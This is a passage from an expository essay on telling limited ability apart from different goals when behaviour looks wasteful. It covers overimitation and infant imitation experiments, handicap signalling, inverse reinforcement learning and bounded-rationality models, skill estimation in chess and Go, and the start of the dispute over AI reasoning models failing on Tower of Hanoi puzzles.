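The researchers used two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Anyone watching the clear box could see that the stick never got past the barrier. Half the chimpanzees and half the children started with each box, then switched. Horner and Whiten measured the share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole:

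| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The figures are medians. The chimpanzees mostly used the top hole when they had no way of knowing that it was useless. Those who had already seen inside the clear box mostly ignored the hole in the opaque box too. So their wasted actions came from missing information and largely disappeared once they had it. In separate tests with rakes, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that could not, which suggests they knew a tool has to touch its target.

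The children copied the useless step whichever box they had. An observer who takes waste as a sign of poor understanding would have to conclude that the chimpanzees understood the box better. Horner and Whiten think this unlikely, because other experiments have shown that children of this age can predict which changes to a device will matter. They also tried to remove any pressure to please the experimenter, who told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room while they did it. Many children put the bolt and door back before calling out that they had the sticker, which left her little evidence of good copying.

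The study was small, with six chimpanzees in each order, but later work supports the contrast. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reviews studies that found overimitation, the copying of useless steps, in children and adults of several cultures but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do. If overimitation indicated a lack of ability, these findings would imply that apes are more capable than children, and children more capable than adults.

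### Do children believe that the useless step works?

One explanation is that children come to believe that the step is necessary. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tested this by giving children reasons not to copy. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. For example, the experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask which action he had needed to get it out. He praised the children when they said that the feather was "silly".

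Right after this training, he opened a largely transparent puzzle with a toy turtle inside, again adding a useless step, and left the room. The children copied the step anyway. Across three puzzles, the odds of a child performing the useless step were about 147, 22 and 5 times as high as for children who had not watched him. The children who had been best at spotting silly actions copied just as often as the others.

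The researchers then told the children that the experiment was over. The experimenter pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked each child to check while he hurried to get ready for the next participant. Copying fell sharply on one puzzle, though it was still about four times as common as among children who had never watched. It did not fall significantly on the other two. In another experiment, a direct instruction to leave out anything "silly and extra" did not significantly reduce copying either. These comparisons included about 30 or fewer children who had received the new treatment, so they could have missed a modest decline, but probably not a strong one.

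Lyons and colleagues conclude that when children see an adult handle an unfamiliar object on purpose, they automatically treat every step as part of how the object works. Two findings support this. Most children who copied a useless turn of a cage found an easier way to turn it than the awkward handle the adult had used, so they cared about saving effort within the step. Children also copied a useless action much less often when it was done on an object that did not touch the one holding the turtle than when a connector joined the two. The researchers think this is because children already know that objects have to touch to affect each other mechanically. But a child who copied for social reasons might also leave out an action on a separate object, because it would not look like part of opening the one with the turtle.

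Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011) report in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* that children keep copying pointless steps even when they lose something by it. This would fit either an automatic belief that the step is needed or a child who thinks it is part of doing the job properly.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe this second possibility, a norm-based view on which the child learns that this is how one does it and thinks anyone who leaves the step out is making a mistake. Similarly, someone who clinks glasses before drinking can know that it does nothing to the drink. On a related view, children copy to share an activity with the adult.

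Asking children about the useless actions they copy helps to show whether they think the actions are necessary or are following custom. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, many children copied useless actions, and older children copied more. Children who copied the actions rated them as sillier than children who left them out did. They are unlikely to have thought the actions both silly and necessary, so a mistaken belief cannot be the main cause at this age. The children Lyons and colleagues tested were younger and might have had a different reason.

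A third explanation is that people copy everything at first and drop what they don't need later. This makes sense when a step takes a few seconds and wrongly leaving it out could make the whole attempt fail. It would also lead people to copy useless steps when nobody is watching them. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a researcher, posing as a visitor, open it with some useless steps. Most of the adults and children who saw this copied every useless step, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody had offered to teach them anything.

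Several of these explanations are probably true, for different people or at different times. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied kind and unkind models equally often at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew more than one way to do the task. The children seem to have copied first to learn and later for social reasons.

A child who believes that removing the bolt helps open the box has a narrow gap in their knowledge, produced by a useful way of learning. A child who thinks that removing the bolt is the proper way to open the box has no such gap, and the observer has mistaken the child's goal. The wasted action does not show in either case that children are worse than chimpanzees at working out how boxes work. Copying unnecessary steps probably helps people learn to use tools that none of them could have invented alone.

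### How infants read an odd action

Infants also notice wasteful actions. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) describes earlier studies in which babies watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. When the researchers removed the obstacle, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so these babies seem to have expected the circle to take the shorter route once it could.

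The researchers then turned to an experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, in which an adult leaned forward and switched on a light by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 67% of 14-month-olds copied her, although they could have used their hands. Gergely and colleagues repeated this demonstration for one group. For another group, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands while she touched the light with her head.

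A week later, nine of 13 infants pressed the light with their heads if the adult's hands had been free, compared with three of 14 if she had been holding the blanket. (The paper gives these shares as 75% and 27%, but its counts work out to 69% and 21%.) Every infant in both groups also pressed the light by hand at least once.

Gergely and colleagues think the infants reasoned, roughly, that an adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have some reason to, so the head may work better. On this account, when the adult is clutching a blanket, the infants infer that she uses her head because her hands are busy, so they have no need to copy her if their own hands are free.

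Bayes' rule shows why the blanket makes such a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the head has some hidden advantage, and that an adult would then use it 90% of the time. If it has no advantage, an adult with free hands would use it 2% of the time, and one with busy hands 90% of the time. After seeing the head touch, the chance of a hidden advantage is

hands free: 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 83%

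hands busy: 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%

When the adult's hands are busy, the odd action doesn't change the probability that the head has a hidden advantage, because the blanket already explains the action. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The same calculation applies to the hypothesis that the adult doesn't know that hands work, so a visible constraint explains away ignorance as well as hidden knowledge. An observer who could not see the blanket would be likely to infer either ignorance or hidden knowledge.

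If Gergely and colleagues are right, the infants assumed that the adult knew what she was doing, much as a club player assumes that a chess program has a reason for an odd move. An infant who assumes this is likely to be right, though here using the head instead of the hands had no advantage.

### Disputes about the head-touch experiment

Infants may not reason like this. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) replicated the original result, with ten of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and four of 14 when they were busy. But the researchers suspected that the blanket simply distracted the infants. In a new condition, the adult wrapped herself in it five minutes earlier and played ball with the infant by kicking, so that the infant could get used to how she looked. Her hands were just as busy during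 the head touch, but 11 of 15 infants copied it.

This is a serious problem for the idea that infants take the adult's constraint into account, since five minutes of play without hands should have made the constraint more obvious. Another condition was meant to have the opposite effect, by distracting infants with red smiley faces on the table while the adult's hands were free. Eight of 15 infants still copied the adult, which was not significantly different from either original group.

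The distraction account also has a difficulty. In the study by Gergely and colleagues, six of the 11 infants who did not copy the wrapped-up adult pointed at her a week later, often smiling or giggling. The researchers took this as a sign that the infants remembered the head touch. If so, the blanket had not stopped them from noticing it. But the infants may have pointed only because they recognised her.

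Paulus and colleagues proposed that infants copy when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants need to put their hands on the table to lean forward, and in the original study only the adult with free hands did the same. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that Paulus and colleagues' results have other explanations. Also, 11 of 15 infants copied a familiar adult in a blanket even though her posture did not match theirs, which counts against the posture theory.

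At least one study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the basic difference. Ten of 20 infants copied the head touch when a blanket covered the adult's hands, and four of ten did when her hands were visible. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The experiments therefore leave open whether 14-month-olds attribute a seemingly wasteful action to a constraint on the agent. An adult observer should still do so, because the calculation does not depend on what infants do.

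### Displays that only the strong can afford

In the examples so far, wasted effort has been at best neutral evidence about ability, but in some animal displays it may be evidence of strength. A peacock's train, for example, takes energy to grow and looks like a burden. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain such displays. As *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* summarises it, a signal has to be a burden to be honest, so that only high-quality animals can bear it. If the train were no burden, weak males would grow the same one and females would learn nothing from it.

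Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that persuaded many biologists. In the model, honest signals can evolve if each increase in the signal harms a weak male more than it harms a strong one. A male does best to enlarge his display until a further increase would harm him more than it helps him, and strong males reach that point with a larger display.

A simpler version has two kinds of male and one size of train. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long train attracts enough females to give a male six extra offspring, but also loses him some by weakening him or making him easier to catch. If a strong male loses two and a weak male eight, the train leaves the strong male four offspring ahead and the weak male two behind. Only strong males should therefore grow long trains, and a female who sees one can infer that its owner is strong.

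Grafen took his results to vindicate Zahavi. *The Handicap Principle*, a review whose subtitle calls the principle "an erroneous hypothesis", argues that the model does nothing of the kind and offers a different explanation of honest signals. Changing the costs in the example shows where the two part ways:

| Offspring a strong male loses | Offspring a weak male loses | Who gains by growing a train | Is the train honest? |
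|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Strong males only | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Both | No |
| 0 | 8 | Strong males only | Yes |

In the second row, the train is a large handicap for every male, but it doesn't indicate strength, because strong and weak males both still gain one offspring by growing it. In the third row, the train is no handicap to a strong male, yet it is still an honest signal. The signal is honest here if a weak male would lose more than he gained by cheating. A handicap to the sender, even a large one, is neither enough to make a signal honest nor necessary for it.

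Growing a train can harm one male more than another even when both use the same amount of energy. Suppose a train takes five units of energy and a bird needs four more to survive the winter. A strong male with ten units would have five left after growing the train and would survive. A weak male with six would have one left and would die. If the strong male had no other use for the energy, he gave up nothing by growing the train, so it wasn't a waste, though it would look like one to an observer who assumed he had as little to spare as the weak male.

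An agent that runs a simulation a thousand times might be showing off in the same way. The runs are evidence of computing power if others reward the agent for having it and a weaker agent could not do as many without neglecting something vital. An observer would need to know that the agent has an audience, and what a weaker agent would have to give up to do the same.

That second kind of harm is hard to see just by watching, even in birds, because the weak males that would suffer from a long train mostly don't grow one. To measure it, a biologist would have to give weak males longer trains and see how many survive.

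## Separating lack of ability from a different goal

An observer often knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do, and has to infer both from the same behaviour. A chess player who gives away their queen may be a weak player trying to win or a strong one letting a child win. A biologist who lengthens the trains of weak male birds avoids this problem and can count the survivors, because survival clearly benefits a bird.

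Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker hand with the same ambiguity. Alice's cards lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet, so they compare hands. She may want money and think Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems so confident. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet.

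### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem precise by dividing an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner p is the procedure, good or bad, that turns R into actions, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits. Together they produce the agent's policy π, which is what it does in every possible situation:

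p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy, π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with π if together they produce it, and the observer wants to know which compatible pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any policy, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce that policy.

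Suppose an agent has simulated a process once. It can now reuse the saved answer or run the simulation again, and it runs it again. At least four pairs explain this:

| Explanation | Reward for reusing | Reward for rerunning | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited agent with an ordinary goal | 1 | 0 | Seeks the higher reward but overlooks the saved answer |
| Perfect planner with an odd goal | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
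| Planner that works against its own goal | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Planner that ignores reward | 0 | 0 | Always reruns |

All four explanations predict that the agent will rerun the simulation, so seeing it do so a thousand times does not help the observer choose between them.

The observer could make computation scarce. Suppose the agent then reuses the answer. This fits the first row if the agent looks harder for savings when it needs them, and it fits the second if the agent's reward function gives 1 for rerunning when computation is plentiful and 1 for reusing when it is scarce. The second explanation works for any number of situations, because R can always give 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The problem remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, where the observer knows the whole policy in advance.

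Other ambiguities about goals are less serious. Doubling every reward changes neither what a perfect planner does nor which things the agent prefers. If we knew the agent was a perfect planner, we could learn a lot about its goals by watching it in enough different environments, but more environments may not help if the planner is also unknown.

The result does not affect lower bounds on capability, since the agent did run the simulation. But the perfect planner is always one of the candidate explanations, so no behaviour, however clumsy, can establish an upper bound without a further assumption about what the agent wants.

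### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

Most people would dismiss the last three rows of the table as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits, does not justify this, although it is the natural justification to try. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

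Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program that produces a compatible pair is 10,000 bits long. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy π. Another 50 bits of code could build the perfect planner's pair by giving a reward of 1 to whatever π does. Similarly short additions build the pairs in the last two rows. Each of these contrived pairs therefore needs at most about 10,050 bits, so they are always among the simplest compatible pairs.

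The rule also has trouble telling a goal from its opposite. If we negate the reward function and make the planner seek low numbers instead of high ones, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation is only a few bits longer. Those bits could still matter, since the usual version of the rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, and ten would make it about 1,000 times less likely. But which explanation is longer depends on the programming language. In a language that has a short command for "find the lowest" and none for "find the highest", the original pair would need the extra bits. It would be strange if our view of whether Alice wants money depended on that choice of language.

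Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the contrived ones. One of their reasons is that a reasonable pair has to specify which parts of behaviour are mistakes. People will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and most of us would call this a bias. They also pay more for chocolate that tastes better, which we call a preference. Both facts are in the policy, but nothing in it marks one as a bias and the other as a preference. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for it despite thousands of years of interest.

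I would not put much weight on this conjecture, because the reasonable pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If people really do have goals and pursue them with limited planning, describing the goals and the limits may be the most compact way to describe what they do. The same argument would apply to physics. We could replace the laws of nature with a single, only slightly longer law that events will be whatever those laws would have produced, regardless of how the universe began. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison isn't perfect, since a brain may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a reward function.

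Preferring explanations that are quick to compute does not solve the problem either. A planner that ignores reward takes no longer to run than the policy π itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perfect planner can also avoid the slow step of checking the reward for every action, provided it has access to the reward function's code. It can then detect that the reward function is built from π and run π instead.

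### What extra assumptions can do

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

One reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the result, replied with an example from his kitchen that morning. He had picked up a knife and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich. He thought this was enough to reject any reward function on which he had wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a particular reward function is easy to rule out this way, but replied that a huge number of others would remain, many simpler than the right one. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all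 would amount to writing out the right reward function by hand.

Another reader suggested looking for series of trades that leave someone worse off. Suppose a person gives an A and an E for a B, swaps the B for a C, and swaps the C for an A. They end up where they started, minus an E. If they later give up an A for ten Es, they evidently value Es, so losing one looks like a mistake. This inference from waste needs the same premises as the others. As the reader acknowledged, it also assumes that trading has no value in itself, since someone who enjoys trading might willingly give up an E to make three trades.

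Looking inside the agent can also help. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she matches the bet when that chance is high or when it is low. But we would have to be confident that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

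### What stays uncertain when the planner is known

Most methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, assume a particular planner. Even with that assumption, behaviour usually fits more than one reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, for one standard planner, behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a bonus that depends on the agent's situation. For example, suppose we add 5 points for entering a room and subtract 5 for leaving it. An agent that starts and ends outside the room and does not discount later rewards gets the same total as before, so it has no reason to change its route. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the same plans remain best.

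A wrong assumption about the planner, meaning how an agent turns preferences into actions, can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any simple account of human planning will be wrong to some degree, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions in psychology. They therefore work out which errors about the planner an observer can make before the inferred goals become misleading. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which assuming the wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and assuming a more accurate one reduced those errors. Imperfect assumptions can therefore be useful, but a small mistake about the planner may still cause a large mistake about the goal.

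### The noisy-choice model

The most common assumption is that agents usually choose well but make random errors. In the Boltzmann model, an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to

e^(β × R(a))

R(a) is the value of action a to the agent, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses the better option. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If one of two options is better by one unit, an agent with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and an agent with a β of 5 chooses it 99.3% of the time.

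β can't be read directly as a measure of ability, because only β multiplied by R affects the choice. An agent with β at 2 and a reward difference of one unit between its options behaves exactly like an agent with β at 1 and a difference of two. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, also notes that rescaling the reward can be indistinguishable from changing the amount of noise. The model therefore can't by itself distinguish a careful agent with a weak preference from a careless one with a strong preference.

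The apparent errors may be deliberate choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists derive the same formula from agents who always choose what is best for them but have passing preferences that the observer can't see. A commuter might take a slower train one day because a friend is on it. If these hidden preferences follow a certain probability distribution, the commuter's choices look exactly like those of someone who makes random mistakes.

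The model also works poorly for habits, because it assumes that each error is independent. If an agent chooses the worse option 20% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about one in ten million. An observer who uses the model and sees such a run will therefore soon conclude that the agent prefers that option. For example, a person who takes the same needlessly long route to work every day would seem to prefer it, even if they just didn't know a shorter one.

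Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the model also ignores how hard it is to find the best action. They imagine an agent in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. When both are easy to find, it goes to the orange one. In another maze the path to the orange star is just as long but much harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue one. The natural explanation is that it prefers orange but can't search far enough ahead.

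In the Boltzmann model, the chance of choosing orange depends only on the values of the two stars and β, so it must be the same in easy and hard mazes. Suppose the agent chooses orange in all of ten easy mazes and none of ten hard ones. The model fits these choices best with a 50% chance in every maze, which implies either that the agent has no preference or that it chooses at random. Even then, the probability of the observed choices is only about one in a million, so the fit is poor. The model also fails to show that the agent prefers orange and that its search is limited.

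### Inferring how far an agent searches

Jacob and colleagues instead model the limit on search directly. Each agent has an inference budget of b steps of computation. The observer doesn't know b, so the probability of action a in situation s is a sum over all the possible budgets, each weighted by how likely it is:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

Jacob and colleagues then find the reward function and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable. They call this a latent inference budget model because the budget is hidden.

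To see how this separates a goal from a limit, suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is equally likely to have a budget of 2 or 20. In the easy maze both budgets lead it to its favourite star 90% of the time, so its choice there is good evidence about which star it prefers but no evidence about its budget. In the hard maze an agent that prefers orange reaches it 90% of the time with the large budget and 10% with the small one. If we already know that it prefers orange and then see it go to the blue star, the chance that it has the small budget rises from 50% to

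0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

The sum over budgets could take a lot of computation, since the observer has to work out what the agent would do with each one. Separate searches for every budget from 1 to 20 steps would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever they stop. A single 20-step search includes all the shorter ones, so the observer can run it once and record the answer after each step.

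They first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, estimated the value of the places they could reach, and usually moved towards the best one. The method recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model found no significant differences between the agents. The researchers then applied it to human data from a language game and from chess. These are the percentages of cases that each model predicted correctly:

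| Task | Budget model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Next move in the mazes | 44 | 20 |
| Colour that a speaker meant, players grouped by skill | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colour that a speaker meant, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Next chess move, players grouped by rating | 44.17 | 43.77 |

The baseline in the first three rows is a Boltzmann model. For chess, it is a stronger model that also searches but varies how much the search relies on the moves people usually play.

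The maze result is the most impressive but the least informative about real agents, because Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same model they then fitted. It shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. They suggest that the method's remaining mistakes in the mazes come from wrong estimates of how much each exit was worth to the agents, so the method may have been better at finding the agents' limits than their goals.

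In the language game, a speaker sees three colours and has to describe one of them so that a listener can pick it out. If two of the colours are shades of purple, a good speaker might call the bluer one "blue". The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about what the other player will think. The budget model predicted no better than the rival model, and a model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%. But the inferred budgets made sense. The weakest pairs seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. This extra reasoning appeared only in the hardest rounds.

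The chess budgets also rose, as expected, with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The time allowed is the best check, because more time lets people think for longer. The opponent's rating adds less evidence, since players mostly meet people of similar strength.

An inferred budget is the amount of search a particular program would need to play moves similar to a person's. It doesn't directly measure how far the person looks ahead. A grandmaster who recognises a good move at a glance might get the same budget as a weaker player who calculates for ten minutes. The budget therefore doesn't separate knowledge from computation, though both are part of the player's ability.

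### Which assumptions do the work

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the budget model excludes their alternatives from the start. In the star example, an agent with unlimited foresight might go to the blue star because it dislikes mazes with many dead ends. Jacob and colleagues rule this out by attaching rewards only to the exits, with the same values in every maze. They also specify how the agents search and estimate the value of unexplored places. In chess, they assume that every player wants to win, so a player who loses on purpose would look like one who hardly thinks.

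These assumptions are reasonable for most chess games, but much less so for an agent that repeats a planet's history, since we don't know what it wants or how it plans.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) relax one of these restrictions in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* by letting foresight vary from moment to moment. They studied 52 people who steered a pedestrian across roads in a simulator and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. They fitted several planners, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps, and a component that weighted the planners according to the situation. The combined model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole future.

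Kim and colleagues say their main assumptions are that the planners all share one reward function, that each has a limited horizon, and that the mixture depends on the situation. The shared reward function matters most for separating goals from limits, because if a driver's goals also changed under pressure, the method could only represent that as a change in foresight. The better predictions also don't prove that the inferred horizons are real, because a mixture of several planners is more flexible than one. Measures based on the inferred horizons did correlate with people's reports of anxiety and of acting impulsively, which is some support from outside the tasks.

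### Working out a goal from a failed plan

An observer who knows roughly how an agent plans can infer what it wants even from its failures. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, tested this in mazes with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one example, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, and it never gets the gem. Most people watching would say that the agent wanted the blue gem but failed to think ahead. An observer who assumed good planning would have to conclude that it hadn't wanted that gem.

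Tan and colleagues model an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly chosen limit, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The observer considers many combinations of goal and plan, and keeps those that match what the agent does. Randomness enters when the agent plans, rather than at each step as in the Boltzmann model. One bad plan can therefore explain a series of bad moves, so the observer need not treat each move as a separate accident or as evidence of an odd goal.

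In another example, an agent picks up one key and seems to be heading for the yellow gem, then goes back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. Under the planning model, this is strong evidence that it wants the blue gem. The Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because under that model an agent quite often makes a random move and then undoes it.

Tan and colleagues compared both models with the judgements of people who watched ten such routes, six of which were inefficient or failed. The planning model's estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. This pilot study had only eight participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. Agreement with people also shows only that the model's assumptions are similar to theirs, and both could be wrong in the same way.

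A better test of those assumptions is whether the method finds the true goal when the agent plans differently from the model. When five people controlled the agent, the method's best guess three-quarters of the way through was right 79% of the time in the gem mazes (chance is 33%) and 73% of the time in a block-spelling puzzle (chance is 20%). But accuracy in the block puzzle fell from 87% to 43% when the agent was a program that estimated its distance from the goal much more crudely than the method assumed.

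The method also needs a complete list of possible goals. In these mazes the agent could want only one of three gems, so using up a key and getting stuck had to count as a failure. If the list had included opening a particular door, the same route might have been a success, with no evidence of poor planning.

### Estimating skill from moves

In board games everyone knows the goal, so researchers can estimate ability without first inferring the goal. According to *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026), early methods rated players by how far their moves departed from the best ones, and strong chess programs have since made these comparisons more reliable.

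*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of evidence to estimate a player's strength: a score from a network trained to tell stronger players' moves from weaker ones', how likely players at various levels would be to choose the same moves, and how much the moves lost according to a strong program. Given 20 games by players of the same rank, the method picked the correct rank out of 11 in Go 91.7% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best earlier method. In chess, with eight groups, it was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 79.5%.

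The method was much less accurate with a single game, finding the exact group 37.5% of the time in Go and 32.2% in chess, though it was usually within one group of the right answer.

The amount that players lost through their mistakes added almost nothing to accuracy. Without it, accuracy over 20 games was 91.9% in Go and 85.0% in chess. Leaving out the comparison with players at various levels instead lowered accuracy to 86.4% and 82.2%. This suggests that an observer learns more from knowing what level of player typically makes a move than from adding up the losses from mistakes. It doesn't show that mistakes are uninformative, because the comparison may already reflect their size.

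This approach needs many games by players whose ranks are known. Kuboki and colleagues trained on 55,000 games of Go and 104,000 of chess. It also relies on players trying to win in the usual way. The researchers measured losses in Go by points, so AlphaGo's habit of giving up points when it was ahead would count as a series of losses. A strong player who deliberately chose a beginner's typical moves would probably get a beginner's rank.

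Even when a player is trying hard, their move may not show how deeply they think. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, study games in which each player has to predict the other. A player at depth 0 doesn't consider the opponent at all, a player at depth 1 gives the best reply to depth 0, and so on. Suppose two players each claim some of ten coins, and both get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a player at depth 0 claims seven, a player at depth 1 claims three and a player at depth 2 claims seven again, so an observer who sees a claim of seven can't tell whether the player is at depth 0 or depth 2.

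Zhang and Sarkar therefore design games in which each depth leads to a different move. In one of them, five players sit in a ring and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. A player earns bonuses for choosing exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side or 7 more than the neighbour on the other. Players at depths 0 to 9 choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, respectively. Players at depth 10 choose 20 again, so a choice of 20 could come from either depth 0 or depth 10.

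The researchers used four such games to test four language models. When told how deeply the opponents reasoned, the models mostly reasoned to the right depth, and their mistakes came from miscounting the levels, not from choosing the wrong reply. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to work out the opponent's depth from 30 of its earlier moves.

A game like this makes it much clearer how deeply a player reasons, but only if the player wants the bonuses. Someone who picks 15 because it is their lucky number makes the same move as someone who has reasoned to depth 5.

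## AI models that give up early or take needless steps

Whether a player is really trying also matters in a dispute about AI reasoning models. The dispute began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at Apple, reported that the models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. Near the point of failure, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the models knew how to solve many of the puzzles but had stopped because the answers were so long.

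### The Tower of Hanoi and the collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The quickest way is to move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

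M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same.

The length matters because the models had to write out every move. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple's paper, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, the words or pieces of words that models write in.

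| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

The Claude and DeepSeek models in Apple's tests could write up to 64,000 tokens. That is enough for a 12-disk solution, with limited room for working, but not for a 13-disk one.

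Apple's researchers used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap places by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

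On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on the largest ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. The decline in the amount of reasoning near this point was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

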